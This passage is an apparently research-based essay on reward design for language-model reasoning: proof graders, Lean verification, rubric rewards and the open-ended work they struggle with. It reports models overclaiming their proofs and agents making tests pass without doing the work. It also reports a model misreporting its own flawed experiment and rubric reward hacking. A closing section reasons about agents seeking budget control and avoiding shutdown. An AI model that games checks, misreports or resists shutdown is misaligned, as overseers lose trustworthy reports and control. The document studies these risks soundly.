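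The two studies together suggest that answer rewards improve reasoning when sound reasoning is the best available way to reach the answer. These rewards give the model little incentive to write sound reasoning when it can get the answer another way, and no incentive to correct a mistake that doesn't change the answer.

### Answer-trained models on olympiad proofs

Proof problems have no short answer that a program could check. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model tried every problem four times, and two human experts graded each proof out of 7, so a perfect total was 42.

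The original DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, averaged 2.0 points on the USAMO. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 attempts was a perfect proof. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, 12.6 points. USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so having to write proofs doesn't explain the whole difference. But some of the errors suggest that training on final answers contributed. Models checked a few small cases and assumed that the pattern would always hold, which often works when only the final number is graded. In one attempt, the model QwQ correctly worked out that the solution was every even number, then wrote just "2" in its answer box.

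The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, and they also graded proofs poorly. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the human experts gave them 0.9. Training on such grades would have rewarded many unsound proofs.

Scores rose quickly after that. By July 2025, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, one of its general-purpose reasoning models had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on that year's USAMO. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems at the 2026 IMO, under a standard that gave no points to a proof missing an essential step. An open system also reached the gold-medal threshold, with 30 points. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained it with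 worked examples and reinforcement learning. It wrote, checked and revised its proofs entirely in ordinary language.

Automatic grading improved too. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, human reviewers left almost all of the automatic grades for USAMO 2026 unchanged. Reviewing a grade is easier than assigning one independently and may bias reviewers towards agreement, but the difference from o3-mini's grading a year earlier is large.

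### A grader of proofs and a check on the grader

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how DeepSeek turned such grading into a training reward. The paper points out that matching answers is an unreliable guide to reasoning and useless for theorems. DeepSeek trained a model to grade whole proofs, which the paper calls a verifier, although it is a reward model by the definitions used here.

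They began with 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The grader learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's problems and then give a score $s'$. Its reward was highest when this matched the human score $s$:

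$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward has the same weakness as an answer check. If a proof deserves 0, the grader earns full marks for a score of 0 even if it invents the error that it reports. DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians rate the grader's written analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating $R_{\text{meta}}$ then multiplies the grader's reward:

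$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

An analysis that gives the right score but reports an error that isn't in the proof now earns nothing if the meta-verifier rates it 0. The average rating of the grader's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. But those ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so the increase partly shows that the grader had learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

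The prover, the model that writes the proofs, trained against both kinds of judgement. It had to follow each proof with an evaluation of its own work. If the grader gives the proof a score of $s$ and the prover gives itself $s'$, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\, R_{\text{meta}}$$

The table shows the reward when the meta-verifier fully accepts the self-evaluation.

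| Grader's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that fails earns more reward if it admits the failure, which addresses the false confidence that Petrov and colleagues observed. A correct proof earns much more, so the prover does better still if it finds and fixes its errors before it finishes.

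As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and DeepSeek kept retraining the grader on the new proofs. To label a proof automatically, the grader analysed it many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a 1. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

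The finished model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students in which the best human score was 90. It used a great deal of computation at test time, starting each problem with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then revising the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the grader that trained the model. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a separate comparison on 91 problems, but this is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own grader scored it.

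DeepSeek had rejected learned reward models for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because it expected them to lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeekMath-V2* shows that a learned grader can support successful training if developers check its reasons and keep updating it. It does not show that grading proofs works better than checking answers, because DeepSeek did not train a matching model using answer checks alone.

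The method is also hard to classify as either an outcome reward or a process reward. Each proof gets one score, which GRPO applies to all of its tokens, as it would with a score for a final answer. But the score depends on whether the argument is valid, and later events don't affect it. If writing the whole proof counts as a single action, the score is similar to an overseer's approval of that action. The grader has an easier job than an overseer judging a business plan, however, because everything needed to judge a proof is on the page.

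### Proofs that a program can check

A formal proof removes the need for a learned grader. Lean is a programming language for writing precise mathematical statements and their proofs, and Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians. Its library, Mathlib, contains a large body of results that Lean has already checked and that new proofs can use. A very short theorem looks like this:

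```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` states that two natural numbers give the same sum in either order. The part after it is the proof, which here cites a result from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks that each inference follows from the rules. People can also export a proof and check it with independent software (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

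Let $v_k$ be 1 if inference $k$ is valid and 0 if it is not. A proof with $K$ inferences that ends in the required theorem earns

$$R = \prod_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

This checks every step as well as the outcome, so the face-mask solution from 2022 and the triangle solution with the right area would both fail.

Credit assignment remains difficult, since a long proof still earns a single 0 if one inference fails. When training DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in 2025, DeepSeek reduced this problem by breaking theorems into subgoals. A large model planned the proof as a series of intermediate statements, a smaller one tried to prove each statement, and DeepSeek combined the pieces that Lean accepted into a complete proof for training. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a proof earned 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. The subgoals make success more frequent without requiring a model to judge which steps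 look promising.

Shao, Luo and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's formal prover AlphaProof reached a silver-medal standard at IMO 2024, though with intensive computation, and that another formal prover, Seed-Prover, solved five of the six problems in 2025. DeepSeekMath-V2 also solved five of the 2025 problems, but wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Formal proofs give a more reliable reward, but Petrov and colleagues note that a small error can invalidate an otherwise good argument, and that models are more fluent in ordinary language than in the formal language Lean.

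### The manuscripts of October 2026

The largest collection of AI proofs so far combines both forms. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

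About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Lean's kernel would catch this kind of mistake, which a reader might miss.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement matches the paper's claim. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, quotes Xena's finding that about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the full proof. OpenAI had not claimed that it had, and Xena suspected that the company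 had published some of the formal versions before finishing them.

This gap also matters for training, because a model that could choose the formal statement as well as the proof could earn more reward by choosing easier statements. Developers can prevent this by fixing the statement in advance, but someone then has to translate the original problem correctly. The kernel may also contain mistakes. Xena links to an August 2026 report on a bug that affected the kernel's soundness, its guarantee that it never accepts a false theorem. Xena recommends running further tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on the result.

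In its announcement, OpenAI attributes the proofs only to an internal frontier model and does not say whether the model's training used Lean, learned graders of proofs, final answers or a combination. OpenAI said it would add further formal versions as it obtained them, so Lean had a role in checking the results, but that does not show that Lean supplied the training rewards. The release is strong evidence of what current models can prove, but it provides no evidence about which kind of reward was used to train them.

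## Open-ended work that no verifier can grade

The claim that process-based objectives cannot compete assumes that the success of outcome rewards will carry over from mathematics and code to open-ended work. That is a large part of what people use language models for. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, cite an estimate that 56.4% of real use involves open-ended writing, such as stories, advice and explanations. Developers who want to reward results on open-ended work face three obstacles:

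- People disagree about which story or piece of advice is best, so developers have no correct answer to store.
- The results of a public policy or a long research project may arrive too late to train on.
- A check may capture only part of what people want, as when a program passes its tests but is insecure or hard to change.

Even human graders disagree about open-ended work. Motwani and colleagues cite a study in which experts judging creative writing had an agreement score of about 0.6, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A model trained to predict such judgements cannot be as reliable as a program that compares two numbers.

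### Slow and expensive results

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and a program could check each batch of answers almost instantly. If every step had to wait a month for its results, the same run would take 867 years. Trying more plans in parallel would give each update better information but wouldn't shorten the wait. A developer would have to manage with far fewer updates or find an earlier sign of success.

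Even much shorter delays cause problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because they take a long time to evaluate.

Cost is a similar problem in machine learning research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement. The test covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence about research in general. But it shows how expensive outcome rewards could become even when the result is measurable. At $1,000 per attempt, the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training would cost $5.3 billion.

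### DeepSeek's short run on preferences

When DeepSeek turned R1 into a general assistant, it had to handle questions with no agreed answers. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept rule-based checks for reasoning problems, but added general questions and rewards learned from preferences only for the last 400 steps, because it had found that longer training on the preference rewards could lead to reward hacking.

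To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. The preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, which made the reward model less likely to favor long answers. The helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, so it did not directly reward or penalize the reasoning trace. A separate safety reward covered both the summary and the trace.

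This final stage raised R1's scores on two chat tests, from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard and from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval, while its AIME 2024 accuracy rose by less than two points. Language models judge the answers in both chat tests, and DeepSeek had collected its preference data using ArenaHard's prompt format. Some of the gain may therefore come from R1 learning to write answers that such judges score highly.

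If this stage used the same batch size as the earlier ones, its last 400 steps covered about 205,000 answers, 4% as many as R1-Zero's training. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. It wrote that scaling up pure reinforcement learning on complex tasks of this kind "remains an open challenge".

### Written criteria as rewards

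DeepSeek later replaced reward models that output only a score with a version of the policy that grades work against written criteria. Researchers call such a list of criteria a rubric, after the marking guides that teachers use. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model act as the judge and decide whether an answer $y$ to a question $x$ met each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

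$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a stored answer, the formula becomes an ordinary final-answer check.

One question in their data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies their weights to two invented answers. Answer A works through the formula and recommends 780. Answer B recommends 150 and explains the risk, but shows no calculation.

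| Criterion, in brief | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | Half met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
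| Interprets the blood result behind the formula | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Does not overlook the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Not met | Met |

The weights add up to 5.3, and answer B scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. Answer A scores 0.38 if the judge marks the criterion it half meets as failed, but 0.51 if the judge marks it as passed. A single lenient decision would therefore make training favor the riskier dose.

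Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle. They got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, so the judge can let a dangerous mistake decide the score.

Researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on rubric-based scores and compared it with one trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric. The rubric-trained model showed a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the improvement was 7%. GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and on HealthBench, so the HealthBench gain, unlike the GPQA-Diamond gain, may partly come from fitting how that model grades.

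A second experiment used HealthBench conversations for training and held out 1,000 others for testing:

| Basis for the judge's grade | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The judge's general impression | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

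Using a reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points, and using a reference answer to write the rubric added twelve. Gunjal and colleagues say even their weakest rubric method significantly beat comparison with a reference answer, but it led by only 0.3 points. Much of the benefit came from already having a good answer, which developers can often get for a medical question but not for a policy nobody has tried.

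### Meeting the criteria without doing better work

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The biases include favoring long answers, flattery, and answers that vouch for their own quality. Suppose one answer has a true quality of 0.7 and gains 0.05 from bias, while another has a true quality of 0.6 and gains 0.25. The judge gives them 0.75 and 0.85 on average, so training favors the worse answer. Noise tends to cancel out over many answers, but a consistent bias does not. Reward hacking in this model means that the average value of $B$ grows during training.

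Motwani and colleagues observed such a divergence when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories under a fixed rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version did not consistently improve. Its writing became more repetitive, and some stories contained stray non-English words. The researchers also trained models on single criteria, such as plot coherence. Over 200 steps, the stories kept improving on the chosen criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

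Rubric Curriculum RL (RcRL) adds a new criterion every 100 steps, before the model exploits the earlier ones too much. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest. A frozen copy of the original model compares eight stories in pairs, and a story's reward on each criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. Suppose a story beats five of the seven others on the newest criterion, two on one older criterion and three on another. Its total reward is 0.5 × 5/7 + 0.25 × 2/7 + 0.25 × 3/7, or about 0.54.

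The table compares versions with and without these two changes. The story results are win rates against the original model on FictionBench, a fiction-writing test.

| Training reward | Story win rate | Improvement on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, direct scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | Not reported |
| Growing rubric, direct scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
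| Growing rubric, pairwise comparisons (RcRL) | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparing answers in pairs mattered most for stories, and adding criteria gradually mattered most for medical answers. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge can score a single answer fairly reliably on a question like "does the answer list all the side effects?", but that the clarity of a plot is harder to score.

RcRL kept improving the stories past 1,000 training steps, while the other methods stopped improving within a few hundred. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons, so the gain probably did not come only from learning what an AI judge scores highly. But the annotators did not compare RcRL's stories with those from the fixed-rubric method. The HealthBench result is also not fully independent, because the researchers built their 13 medical criteria from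 that benchmark's rubrics.

Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a model cannot rely on a simple template. It also has a stronger judge regrade answers during training, because hacking appears late and a single test at the end can miss it. When Motwani and colleagues tried dropping criteria too, the win rate on FictionBench rose from 57.5% to 65.7%, but on another writing test it fell from 61.1% to 55.4%.

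*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that a rubric updated during training adapts only to tricks the policy has already used. Its method simulates the policy's likely tricks and repairs the rubric before training begins. These repairs can only cover tricks that the simulation finds. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a warning from earlier work that gains measured by a model's own rubric grades may not carry over to stronger graders.

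### Judging finished answers and judging steps

Most rubric methods grade a finished answer and give every token in it the same advantage, so they act as outcome rewards for the steps inside it. Their graders are learned and share the weaknesses of other learned graders. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that many reward models become less accurate on unfamiliar subjects, harder questions or new formats of reasoning, all of which can occur in open-ended work.

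A rubric can include criteria about the reasoning, such as the calculation in the bicarbonate example. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize unsound steps even when the final answer is right. These criteria make the grade more informative, but if they are all combined into one score, the training algorithm can't use that score to identify which tokens were at fault.

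However, a rubric grade is not an outcome reward with respect to the outside world. A judge reads medical advice and decides in advance whether it looks good, as an overseer does under MONA, so the grade does not depend on whether the patient recovers. Developers who use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to advice are relying on judgement rather than measured results, without the exact checks that helped outcome rewards succeed in mathematics.

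Whether to grade results or steps matters again when an agent takes many actions. Motwani and colleagues propose, but have not tested, dividing a research task into stages, such as finding sources, combining their findings and writing a report. Each stage would have its own criteria, and training would add the stages one at a time. The grades for each stage would serve as process rewards, but the agent could still gain from choosing sources that make the final report look more impressive, because later grades would count towards the same total.

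*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) also considers rubrics as a source of more detailed rewards for agents. A fair comparison between grading finished work and grading steps would train one copy of an agent with each method, using the same open-ended task, grader and amount of computation. Neither Gunjal and colleagues nor Motwani and colleagues ran this comparison, so their results do not show which kind of grading works better on open-ended tasks.

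### Tests that cover part of the job

Unlike a judge of fiction, software tests apply an exact rule, but the rule covers only some of what the programmer wants. OpenAI researchers found that a reasoning model learned to exploit this gap by making tests pass without doing the work.

The incentive to cheat is greatest on hard tasks. Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts use a shortcut that always passes the tests, and 20% of its honest attempts pass. The average reward is 0.208. If the advantage is the reward minus this average, without dividing by the standard deviation, each shortcut attempt gets +0.79, while honest attempts average slightly below zero. If 95% of honest attempts passed, the shortcut's advantage would be only about +0.05. A rare shortcut therefore spreads much faster on tasks the agent can seldom do properly, which are the tasks where developers most want it to improve.

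The Qwen Team greatly reduced such cheating in software repair by adding a monitor that penalized shortcuts, and repairs made without them became more common. The monitor's task was easier than a general overseer's because it only had to recognize forbidden actions, such as looking up the published repair, not decide which repair would work best.

Even when an agent obeys a ban on known shortcuts, it can write code that is slow, confusing or unsafe in situations the tests do not cover. Rubrics could cover some of these qualities, although a learned judge would have its own biases. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that one group used verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions, and that the mixture beat either kind alone. This is encouraging for training one model on many kinds of work, but it does not show that a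 rubric can fill the gaps in a particular test suite.

### How current models perform at real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested how well models could do its own employees' jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. They consider this a failing score because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

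The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have accepted this work.

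Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results.

These results fit the idea that training on checkable rewards helps most with checkable work, but they do not establish it. The developers have not disclosed how they trained these models, and open-ended tasks may be harder for other reasons, such as missing background information. The gap may be temporary. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the October study because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

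### Two forecasts for long tasks

One forecast is that better graders and simulated environments will extend outcome training to long, open-ended tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that AI trained by reinforcement learning will surpass people at any task a verifier can effectively evaluate, however complex. It suggests that models could check their results with tools, including biological or chemical reagents for real-world tests. For work that remains hard to verify, DeepSeek hoped someone would develop a more robust reward model.

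Several findings suggest that graders will improve. Liu and colleagues find that models that reason better are usually better judges, especially in mathematics and coding. In Motwani and colleagues' experiments, training on a model's own comparisons helped larger models more. The trained models' win rate against their original versions was 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. Automatic grading of olympiad proofs also improved greatly between 2025 and 2026. But a proof contains everything a grader needs to judge it, whereas a policy proposal's success also depends on how people react.

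A simulator can provide some of the missing results. An agent that manages a chain of shops could simulate a year of running the chain in a few minutes, then start again thousands of times. This removes the delay, but the reward is only as good as the simulation. If the simulated customers never object to hidden charges, training will favor hidden charges. Simulators should help most where people know the rules that determine the result, as with much software. They are less promising for policy, because the main uncertainty is often how people and institutions will respond.

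The opposing forecast is that feedback based on foresight will have an advantage where outcomes are missing or easily gamed. Ought based its case for process supervision largely on long tasks of this kind. It also described a compromise for business advice, in which a system learns to imitate actions that people choose in advance and uses predictions of long-term results only to decide between actions that look about equally good, which limits the harm those predictions can do. Suppose the shops' owner scores two delivery contracts 0.80 and 0.79 and a misleading price scheme 0.30. A prediction of profit could decide between the contracts but could not lead the system to choose the price scheme.

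The lack of outcomes is a problem for overseers too. Someone who approves vaccine policies may not learn for decades which approvals were mistakes, and meanwhile has little feedback to improve their judgement. Uesato and colleagues' rule limits outcome feedback to tasks with a reliable and complete measure, but on other tasks an overseer's feedback may be no better. Foresight-based feedback is most promising where people can recognise a good next step long before they can measure its final effect, as an experienced scientist often can when choosing an experiment.

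Neither forecast has been tested on tasks lasting weeks or months. On short open-ended tasks, reinforcement learning has spread beyond verifiers, mostly by using judges that assess the work without seeing its real-world effects. On long tasks, a mix of the two approaches seems more likely than either one alone. Developers could measure the results that are available, use overseers to judge the rest, and penalize harmful conduct along the way. Companies may also train on profit or user engagement because those numbers are easy to collect, so poor measures could become common even if they don't produce better work.

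### Why long tasks increase instrumental pressure

Money, influence and protection from interference are of little use in a self-contained mathematics problem, which ends when the model gives its answer. When a task takes months, an agent can use them for the rest of the task once it has acquired them, so the benefit can outweigh the effort of acquiring them.

Suppose an agent sells one batch of shoes a day and its reward is total sales. It could stop selling for five days to gain control of the advertising budget, which would raise its sales by 20% on every remaining day. This would reduce its total from 10 batches to 6 on a 10-day task, but raise it from 100 to 114 on a 100-day task. Gaining control of the budget increases total sales on any task longer than 30 days, although the agent's goal is the same whatever the task's length.

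The same reasoning applies to avoiding shutdown. If managers have a 1% chance of permanently stopping the agent each morning, it would lose an average of about 0.01 days of work on a one-day task but about 37 days on a 100-day task. An outcome reward would favor actions that made the managers less likely to stop the agent, unless the reward also penalized those actions.

Training can reinforce a power-seeking strategy only if the agent tries it, or tries something similar enough for the lesson to carry over. Long real-world tasks provide few attempts, which slows this and all other learning. Fast simulators would remove that limit and could give an agent thousands of chances to discover that control over budgets or managers increases its reward. The tools that make outcome training practical on long tasks could therefore also strengthen the agent's incentive to seek power.
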